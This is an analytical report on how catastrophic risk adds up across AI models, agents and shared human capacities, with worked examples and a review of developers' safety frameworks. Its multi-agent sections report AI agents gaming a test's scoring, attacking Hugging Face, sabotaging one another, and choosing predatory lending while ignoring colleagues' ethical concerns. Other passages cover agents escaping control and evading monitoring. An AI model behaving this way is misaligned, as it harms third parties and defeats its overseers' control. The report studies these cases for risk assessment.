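The choice of baseline matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts comparisons with other available models as one useful measure, but argues that justifying an open-weight release by how little risk it adds to the previous one "would be a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", because a developer can quickly roll back a closed model but cannot withdraw an open one.

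Suppose a developer will publish any model that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Ten successive models that each add 0.2 points would all pass. Each increase is measured from the level the previous model left, so unless defences improve, the ten together add exactly 2 points. This is true however much the models' risks overlap, because each increase counts only the risk that earlier models had not already added. A regulator could cap the total, much as it caps the phosphorus in a river, but it could not order anyone to reduce the risk already added.

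The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, still compares a new open-weight model with what is already available. It treats the added risk as minimal if the model only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It calls for the most intensive testing when a release exceeds closed models, standard evaluations when it equals them, and simplified evaluations when it is well below them. Yet Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a large one, and tell developers to review periodically whether the release threshold should change.

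Ranking models by capability can miss the effect of their spread. Suppose closed models could help with a certain attack, but monitoring keeps all but ten people from using them for it. A weaker open-weight model, well below the frontier, might still be capable enough to help, and might put the attack within reach of 1,000 unmonitored people. In the table above, that raises the yearly risk from 1% to 63%.

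Other parts of the framework would cover this case. Tse and colleagues tell developers to test what a skilled attacker could extract through fine-tuning, and to set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They would judge a release by whether the exposure it creates exceeds what society can absorb at the time, much as an environmental assessor starts from how much pollution a river can tolerate, though they rely on overall judgement where the assessor has a number. A developer that looked only at the ranking would face weaker requirements, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models that trail the frontier, would benefit from that reading.

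The framework leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. But if part of that risk comes from careless operators, open release could increase it, because more people would run the model and the developer couldn't shut down a copy that one of them failed to contain.

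## Harm that arises from several AI systems together

Addition, independence, the maximum rule and spread all start from the risk that each model or holder poses separately. Some harms arise only when AI systems affect one another, so they have no such figure for each model or holder.

Here, systems interact when the risk with all of them present exceeds what their stand-alone risks predict. A system's stand-alone risk is its chance of causing the catastrophe when the others are absent. Suppose systems A and B each have a stand-alone risk of 0.1% per year, but the chance of catastrophe is 2% per year when both are running. The figures in this section's examples are invented. Without interaction, the total would be between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how much the failures overlap, so 2% is ten times the upper limit.

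The sum of the systems' individual risks is still an upper limit on their combined risk, but only if each risk is estimated for a world containing both systems. Stand-alone figures describe worlds containing only A or only B. With both present, A might cause the catastrophe in 1.2% of futures and B in 1%, with an overlap of 0.2%, for a combined risk of 2%. Testing A alone would not have produced the 1.2% figure. Sometimes the harm can't be attributed to either system because each supplies a part that the other needs, and the assessor then has to treat the pair as a separate source of risk.

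The size of the interaction is

excess = R(A and B together) − [R(A alone) + R(B alone)]

or 1.8 percentage points here. Comparing the total with the sum is a strict test, because a total above the sum is above the predictions of all three null models. A total below the sum proves less. If A and B would fail in the same futures anyway, their total without interaction is 0.1%. An interaction that raised it to 0.15% would go unnoticed.

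The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten models form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each model adds 0.1 points of risk alone and each pair adds 0.05, ten models add 1 point individually and 2.25 points through their pairs. Twenty models add 2 points individually and 9.5 through their pairs.

Contact between AI systems can also lower risk. In one case reported by the research group Bau Lab (2026), an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) noticed a recurring attempt at manipulation. Without being told to, it warned a second agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

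*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of such effects. It sorts failures by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. For accumulation, it matters more how one system affects another, which can happen by four main routes.

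### Complementary abilities

One AI system may supply what another lacks. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that testing models one at a time can miss harms that come from using them together. A year later, Hammond and colleagues warned more broadly that groups of agents could acquire dangerous capabilities that no member has.

Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a group of agents may lack safety properties that every member has, such as accepting correction. His clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group ran a team of Claude agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the harm spread across the team. Because the agents were all Claude, the case shows the effect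 of dividing up work more than that of combining different abilities.

### Messages between agents

When AI agents act on each other's output, the group can settle on a course that its members would reject. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated consultancies and software teams made up of AI agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. On every task, the groups did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one than a single agent.

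In one task, a bank asked for ways to make its consumer loans more profitable. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The specialists in such teams focused on their own parts of the job. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations.

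The size of the effect varies by model. The gap in ethics was much smaller with the later Opus 4.5. It was also smaller with other companies' models, though their single agents scored lower on ethics to begin with.

### Mutual reaction at speed

Systems can interact without communicating if each reacts to something the others change. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Automated trading programs deepened the fall by reacting to price movements that other programs had caused.

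A simple loop shows why tests of single programs don't predict this. Suppose that some outside shock lowers a price by 1%, and that each program responds to any fall by selling enough to cause a further fall one-fifth as large. With n programs, the total fall F satisfies

F = 1 + 0.2 × n × F, so F = 1 / (1 − 0.2n)

One program turns the 1% fall into 1.25%, which looks harmless. Adding up the separate effects of four programs gives a 2% fall, but the formula gives 5% because the programs also react to one another's sales. With five programs, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

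Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a computing version of this problem. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They began requesting access up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each instruction was harmless alone, but together they led the agents to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

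Speed makes such feedback loops worse because people have little time to step in. Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops among the "destabilising dynamics" they want researchers to monitor.

### Failures passed along a supply chain

An AI product usually combines components from several companies, and a small error in one can grow as others act on it. Neumann and Singh call this a cascade in their 2026 conference paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health support chatbot that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's AI service classifies the case as a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report on someone who was briefly stressed.

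No component did anything absurd, so an auditor who checked each one separately might pass them all. Testing the finished chatbot might reveal the bad outcome, but the auditor couldn't easily trace its cause because each company sees only the part it controls. Neumann and Singh add that agents will make such chains harder to audit by choosing tools and services as they go, so the chain an auditor tested may not be the one that runs next time.

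That example is hypothetical and its harm is small. A catastrophic version would have to disrupt something like a power grid. Suppose a grid operator buys a forecasting model that is badly wrong one day in a thousand. The errors do no damage while an engineer reads every forecast. Later the operator installs another company's system, which acts on the forecasts automatically. Each product has a stand-alone risk of zero, but together they could cause a blackout.

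### Interaction and common cause

AI systems can behave alike without contact when their behavior has a common cause. In separate runs of a fiction-writing experiment, several of Anthropic's agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in different runs could not have copied the title, and chose it because they ran on the same model.

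One way to distinguish interaction between AI systems from a fault they share is to imagine cutting every link between them. The risk would fall if the systems were interacting and stay the same if they shared a fault. Shared faults keep the total risk below the sum of the systems' separate risks, while interaction can push it above that sum.

In practice they often occur together. The agents that flooded the job queue all tried the same tactic, probably because they were alike, but this did damage only because they shared a queue. Anderson worries about a more dangerous version, in which many copies share an environment, such as a company's code base, and some feature of it makes them all misbehave at once.

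### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

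Besides imitating one another, the agents coordinated their work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received tasks that traced back to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, so that the others could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

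If so, the group had abilities that no test of a single agent would have revealed. But METR ran no experiment to check this, and notes that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. The agents' main aim was to find a general way to cheat the test's scoring, and they never found one during the period METR studied.

It is also unclear how much contact changed the agents' behaviour. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. The behaviour may have spread through contact, but Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A fair comparison would run the same agents through the same test without contact and count how many attacked anything.

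### Copies or models

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is weak evidence that risk accumulates across different developers' models. It is much better evidence that risk may accumulate across running copies rather than across models. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, which lets them spread the cost of training over millions of instances.

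Copies accumulate in two ways. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that each copy of a model with that tendency has a 1% chance of acting on it. One copy carries a 0.02% risk. If the copies never meet, 1,200 of them carry a risk of

0.02 × (1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰) ≈ 2%

The risk grows a hundredfold and then levels off at 2%, as it did with the shared training method. Interaction between systems can raise the risk above 2%. Copies of a model that is harmless alone may still do harm as a group, as the agents rewriting the same software did.

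This second kind of accumulation depends on how many copies can affect one another. At OpenAI, about 1,200 could, far fewer than the tens of thousands running. That figure could not have been inferred from the number of models the company had released or the number of copies in use.

The mix of models also matters. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that, under peer pressure, agents' accuracy fell more steeply in groups from one model family than in mixed groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from simulated games that a model can rank highly on standard tests and still undermine cooperation when many copies interact. The games were deliberately simple, and the study presents its results as signs of risk rather than forecasts.

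Developers rarely test for any of this. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in the reports that companies publish with their models: some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. A company can test groups of copies of its own model, but testing them alongside a rival's agents requires the rival's cooperation or access to its model. No single company could switch off a mixed group that went wrong.

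### Measuring interaction against a null model

Ecologists judge synergy against a null model, but AI researchers use the word more loosely. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that most such claims about AI are too informal to compare or properly dispute.

Some experiments do state a baseline. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models tasks that one model could solve alone, but split the necessary information between the partners. Their baseline was the pair's stronger member working alone with all the information, which resembles the ecologists' dominance model. Across 11 models and 32 tasks, the pairs usually did worse than this baseline, and the weakest models succeeded about half as often as they did alone. The partners made unfounded claims, failed to ask each other questions,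 and accepted answers without checking them.

By that baseline, the combination was antagonistic. But Sun and colleagues measured ability, and chose tasks where neither model could supply an ability the other lacked. Two models that share information poorly may still be dangerous together if each can do something the other can't.

Anthropic had 45 coordinating agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned area alone. With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (small units of text), and the independent agents found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens. The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their 266 were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two methods seemed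 about equally efficient per token. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where working in parallel lets attackers do more before defenders respond.

The comparison in Shen and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring harm, because it scores ethics as well as success. However, it compares a team with one agent doing the whole job, so it shows that a team can behave worse than one agent but not how much each member would have contributed alone.

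Riedl and Rosas propose a formal criterion. It divides the information that two agents' behaviour gives about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, and synergistic information only from both together. Under the criterion, a group's behaviour is emergent only if some of the information is synergistic. Researchers can calculate three quantities from the data (the information from each agent alone and from both together), but the formula has four unknown parts. They therefore have to define one part, usually redundancy, and different definitions can give different answers. This choice plays much the same role as the choice of null model in ecology.

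Riedl's earlier study, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), applied this approach to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The measured synergy was significantly above zero, but groups did better only when their members also pursued the same goal. The study concludes that more research is needed to establish convincingly when such synergy arises.

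Synergistic information is also different from extra risk. Suppose two agents can each flip a switch on a pump, each does so at random half the time, and the pump fails whenever exactly one of them has flipped it. An observer learns nothing about whether the pump will fail by watching one agent but can predict it with certainty by watching both, so all the information is synergistic. But the pump fails half the time with both agents present, and it would fail half the time with either agent alone, so there is no interaction by the definition used here.

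None of these experiments estimates the chance that a pair of systems causes a catastrophe and compares it with the chance for each system alone. Where a harm can be simulated safely, a large interaction would not be hard to detect. In 1,000 simulated runs, a pair with a 2% risk would cause the harm about 20 times, compared with about twice if the two systems' separate risks added up to 0.2%. A small interaction would be harder to detect, since distinguishing a 0.3% risk from a 0.2% risk would take tens of thousands of runs. Ten models also form 1,013 groups of two or more, so even 1,000 runs of each group would total about a million.

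## Shared capacities that many AI systems wear down

AI systems that never communicate can still do joint damage if they draw on the same limited capacity. This case most resembles the river that ten factories pollute without any contact with one another. Here the receptor is a capacity society depends on, such as the time of people who repair software, and the load is whatever uses up that capacity.

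A regulator could cap the phosphorus because the receptor was one body of water, the load was measured in kilograms, and the threshold was known to be 60 kilograms a day. The method applies to a shared capacity only to the extent that its receptor, unit and threshold can also be identified. It also matters whether the load uses up the capacity temporarily or destroys it. A volunteer with too many bug reports can catch up once the reports stop, but if the volunteer quits, that capacity is lost.

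### Defenders who repair software

AI models can find many security flaws, and someone has to confirm, repair and test each one. Anthropic's 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws, or about 18 per open-source project. If each flaw took four hours of work (an invented figure, like those in the other worked examples below), a lone maintainer would need nearly nine working days per project. The 266 figure measures the load on maintainers but not how much they can handle.

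The load at least has a natural unit, hours of maintainers' time, and each project has a threshold, the rate at which its maintainers can work. Suppose that they can deal with 21 reports a week and that each company's scanning tool sends them 4. If reports arrive at random and repair times vary widely, a standard formula for queues gives the average delay in weeks between a report and its repair:

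delay = 1 / (repairs possible per week − reports per week)

| Scanning tools | Reports per week | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 days |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 days |
| 3 | 12 | 0.8 days |
| 4 | 16 | 1.4 days |
| 5 | 20 | 7 days |
| 6 | 24 | keeps growing |

The fifth tool sends no more reports than the first, but it adds more than five days to the delay. An assessor who tested each tool alone would find a delay of 0.4 days every time. With six tools, the backlog grows by 3 reports a week, so after six months it holds 78 known flaws. Open-weight models also take roughly six months to catch up in hacking ability, so by then attackers may be able to find the same flaws with a model that nobody monitors.

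Overload can also reduce the capacity itself. If it drives some volunteers away and the rest can handle only 15 reports a week, withdrawing two of the six tools no longer solves the problem, because the other four still send 16 a week.

Reports of software flaws from different sources can duplicate one another, unlike phosphorus. Maintainers have to read every report but fix each flaw only once, so reading time adds up across models even where repair time doesn't. Software as a whole also has no single threshold, because a maintainer with spare time on one project can't easily repair another. One overloaded project might be enough to cause serious harm if hospitals or power companies rely on its software.

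The biggest difference from the river is that AI can also add to the capacity by sorting reports and drafting repairs. The backlog grows only if AI speeds up discovery more than repair.

### People who oversee AI-run work

The receptor here is human reviewers' attention, and the load is the hours of review that AI-run work requires. For example, one person would need 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged in the Hugging Face incident, at one minute each.

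The threshold is harder to see than in the maintainers' case, because overloaded reviewers can avoid a backlog by skimming, checking a sample, or approving everything. Suppose that one AI action in 100 contains a serious error, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the errors when reviewing 100 actions a day but only 20% when reviewing 1,000. The reviewer goes from missing one error every ten days to missing eight a day. A tenfold increase in volume leads to eighty times as many missed errors, but the records still show that someone reviewed every action. To detect this, a company would have to plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

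In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour to become too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee closely. They also expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose business to firms that don't. Reviewers could use AI, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so an AI reviewer may miss the errors it is meant to catch.

Human skill may decline too. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. A profession could lose its future reviewers this way before any model is good enough to do the work.

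Most of this load does not accumulate across developers, because each company's reviewers watch only that company's agents. It does accumulate on overseers that all developers share, such as regulators, courts and outside auditors. A regulator with 20 specialists might be able to handle any one developer's incident but not five at once.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh contrasts her accumulative hypothesis with a decisive one, in which existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events. In the typical decisive scenario, one superintelligent system gains access to nearly everything and keeps accelerating. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each affect only some parts of society directly, but together they wear down its general ability to recover from shocks.

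Suppose society survives any shock smaller than its resilience R, and the yearly chance of a shock of size R or larger is 1/R. At a resilience of 100, the risk is 1% a year. Five AI-driven disruptions then each lower resilience by 10. Any one alone would raise the risk to 1.11%, so assessing the five separately and adding the increases gives about 0.56 percentage points. Together they lower resilience to 50, which raises the risk to 2%, an increase of one percentage point. The fatal shock could be a war or a pandemic unrelated to AI.

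Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, years of disinformation prevent a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

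The scenario doesn't separate the effect of the wear from the effect of the trigger, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. A trigger that a healthy society would easily withstand would make a better test.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that damage spreads, but the world recovered from the disruption, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

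The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic. She says it calls for monitoring in each sector, with shared data and early warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But she leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work. Without it, monitors could detect that resilience was falling but not when it had fallen too far.

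### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss that needs no triggering shock. What wears down is human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human wants today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
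3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If influence drains from all of them, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or shape events, and eventually even to secure their own survival.

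The argument depends heavily on its second step. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms serve people partly because people have wages to spend. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

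The fifth step is that an obvious remedy might backfire. If automation takes people's wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need them for revenue.

The overall drift could continue even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so safety tests on individual models would find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent, and non-linear. It places much of the remedy outside the models, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

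Human influence has no single unit of measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These indicators measure different things, so they can't simply be summed. Kulveit and colleagues list where any tipping point lies as an open research question.

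#### Owners and opponents

The interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own all the AI systems, the profits still go to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly allows for this. In the milder of its two outcomes, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while their say in economic decisions shrinks. In the harsher one, they can't afford land, energy or food.

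Whether ownership would prevent the harsher outcome depends on who owns the systems and whether the law continues to protect the owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That example shows one group of people losing power to another, not people losing it altogether. Courts, shareholders and voters would also have strong reasons to defend their property, and some would have capable AI advisers.

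People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history suggests that people organise, resist and change how they use a technology. This is somewhat unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken resistance, and that limits on AI would probably only buy time.

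The disagreement comes down to how fast people can win influence back compared with how fast they lose it. Suppose that lost influence, L, runs from 0 to 100 points. AI takes a fixed number of points each year, and people recover

0.1 × L × (1 − L/100)

points a year. The more they have lost, the more they have to win back, but the less power they have left to do it with. Recovery peaks at 2.5 points a year, when half their influence is gone. If AI takes 2 points a year, the loss levels off at about 28. If it takes 3, recovery never catches up and people eventually lose everything. Jedlička's criticism amounts to saying that the recovery term is missing, and Kulveit and colleagues' reply is that the term shrinks as AI spreads. Nobody has measured either rate.

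Jedlička's alternative isn't necessarily safer. He expects serious social conflict over AI, and thinks the most consequential disruption may come from people anticipating advanced AI before it exists. A belief that AI will soon take everyone's job could cause upheaval by itself, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run that ruins a sound bank. An assessor who counted only deployed systems would miss this source of stress.

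### Harms that grow with use

GovAI argues that some harms, such as bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and "AI psychosis", are likely to grow with the number of exposed users. A company that weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weaker puts its own users in new danger. A terrorist might seek out the most harmful model, but people with a medical question don't, so a worse chatbot elsewhere doesn't protect them.

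Expected harm then follows the additive rule closely. If 500 million people use chatbots for health questions and bad advice kills one in 10 million of them each year, 50 people die. If it kills one in 100,000, the toll is 5,000 deaths, enough to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's first framework. A common flaw in a very popular product could therefore be catastrophic because of the number of people using it.

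Most harms of this kind are not catastrophes in the usual sense. One user's death does not make the next more likely, and society can keep functioning. Because the deaths come one at a time, doctors and developers have a chance to notice the pattern and correct it. The slow pace is less reassuring if nobody is counting, since 5,000 scattered deaths are easier to overlook than one disaster. The same chatbots may also save lives by giving good advice, and a fair total would subtract those lives.

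The number of users is only a rough measure of exposure. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air-pollution research. Personal exposure comes from choosing to use an AI system, for example by asking a chatbot about symptoms. Ambient exposure comes from AI built into the information and institutions around a person, which that person can't easily avoid. The paper bases dose on how intensively and for how long people use AI, as pollution researchers multiply concentration by time. It also identifies groups at higher risk, such as adolescents and people in a mental health crisis.

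Whether to count total hours of use or hours per person depends on how harm rises with use. Ten million people using a chatbot for one hour a week and one million using it for ten hours a week spend the same total time on it. If harm rises in proportion to hours, the two groups suffer the same total harm. If only people who use it for more than five hours a week are at risk, all the harm falls on the second group. "AI psychosis" may be closer to the second case. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025) links it to sustained use by vulnerable people. The article suggests that a chatbot available around the clock may add to stress, disturb sleep, and strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. It offers this as a framework for understanding such cases, not as a new diagnosis.

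### Counting models or counting use

A new model adds nothing to this kind of harm if it only takes users from an equally harmful old one. It adds a great deal if it brings in people who would not otherwise have used AI. The change in total harm is

change = N × h_new + S × (h_new − h_old)

where N is the hours of new use, S is the hours that switch from the old model, and h is the harm per hour of each model.

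Suppose people spend 100 million hours a week on an old model that does 2 units of harm per million hours, for a total of 200 units. A new model does 1.5 units per million hours. People move 40 million of the old model's weekly hours to it, which reduces harm by 20 units, but it also attracts 30 million hours of new use, which adds 45. Total weekly harm rises to 225 units, even though the new model is safer per hour.

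The capacities described above behave similarly. Maintainers' workload depends on how many scans people run, and reviewers' workload depends on how much people delegate to AI. A second model that can do the same jobs as the first directly displaces few additional workers, though competition between the two may lower prices and spread automation further. A model that can do a job no earlier model could do creates new uses for AI.

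Counting models is therefore usually the wrong way to measure these harms. A release still matters because a developer can estimate N and S at that point, but the load can then rise for years without another release as more people use the same model for more things.

### AI as a "mental contaminant"

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) applies ideas from environmental health most directly. Šucha argues that AI applications too mild to attract regulation, such as recommendation systems, predictive text and AI assistants, may together contaminate people's mental environment. The receptors, meaning what the contaminants affect, are human abilities: attention, emotional self-control, social connection, independent decision-making and a stable sense of identity.

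Šucha describes exposure in five dimensions: how often people use AI systems, for how long, how strongly the systems shape their thinking, how many different systems they use, and at what age. The number of systems matters here in a way it doesn't for bad medical advice, because an hour with each of five systems might affect someone differently from five hours with one. He also distinguishes three ways exposures could combine: adding up, amplifying one another, or having almost no effect until they cross a threshold.

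The paper proposes measurements but reports no new ones. Its strongest evidence concerns decision-making, where studies link habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. Evidence on the other abilities is weaker. For example, large studies find only small associations between digital technology and adolescents' wellbeing, and experiments on whether a nearby smartphone reduces mental capacity have given mixed results. Much of this research isn't about AI specifically. Šucha labels his claims about cumulative effects on whole populations as speculative and states what findings would weaken them.

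Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that the 1983 US report divided chemical risk assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, assessing exposure, and characterising the overall risk. Šucha makes a start on hazards and exposure, but he has no relation between dose and response, so he can't calculate a risk. His five dimensions also don't combine into one dose. Frequency multiplied by length gives hours of use, but the strength of a system's influence has no unit. He asks what level of attention loss would be dangerous but doesn't answer.

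Šucha also oversimplifies environmental science when he states as a general pattern that cumulative effects exceed the sum of individual exposures. Only about a third of the marine experiments that Crain and colleagues collected showed this. His own three models leave open whether they do, which fits the evidence better.

He acknowledges another limit to his comparison, which is that people can't avoid breathing polluted air but can choose how they use AI and change their habits. He connects the effects he describes to a catastrophe only by speculating that a distracted and dependent public would govern itself badly.

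The most useful part is the plan for testing the idea. Researchers would spend the first three years tracking groups with different levels of AI exposure, using established tests of sustained attention and questionnaires on emotional control. They would check whether cumulative exposure explains differences that age, income and other background factors don't. If it doesn't, Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation is weaker.

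## Company rules that measure risk against competitors' models

Several AI developers have already taken a position on how the risks of different models combine, because their safety frameworks let them consider competitors' models when deciding how strongly to safeguard their own. At least six of the thirteen published frameworks that GovAI surveyed in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

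| Company | Role of other developers' models, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security |
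| Meta | Rates a model "critical" only if some threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments. Its October 2024 update greatly broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that the extra risk "would be small". Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from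 AI and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to another developer's lapse only if it has rigorously confirmed the lapse and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and that August it was applying the framework's cybersecurity threshold to its Astra model (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

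### The rule behind the clauses

Both clauses assume the maximum rule. Suppose a company's model has a capability of 10, and safeguards leave 3 of it accessible to misusers. A competitor's equally capable model leaves 9 accessible. If the company relaxes its safeguards until misusers can get 8, the most they can get from any model is still 9. (This section's worked examples use invented numbers.)

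Even if OpenAI keeps its promise to stay more protective than the other developer, misusers might still get more help from OpenAI's model if it is the more capable one. Only the condition about overall risk would rule that out.

OpenAI's clause applies to every category of risk that its framework tracks, but the maximum rule fits some categories better than others. It fits best where Google DeepMind uses it, to decide how well to protect a model's weights from theft. Anyone able to steal weights from a leading AI company can also download an equally capable open-weight model, so theft would gain them little. For misuse by ordinary customers, the rule works only if attackers know about the riskier model and can switch to it. The rule fits loss of control badly, because each model may have its own chance of escaping. GovAI adds that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful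 behaviour, or exchange code and produce hybrids that are harder to control.

### The developers' reasons

GovAI grants that the basic reasoning is intuitive. Safeguards take time and money, and a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for ones that leave the world no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were the six companies in the table, gives a broader reason in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It argues that a standard fixed at, say, the 2023 level of risk could handicap developers who keep to it while others do not, and that they might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international rules.

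GovAI notes that none of the frameworks openly mentions the fear of falling behind. Anthropic has since warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* in Hürriyet Daily News. GovAI points out that caution can also benefit a company, since a strong safety record may attract customers and staff, prepare the company for regulation, and protect its reputation after an accident.

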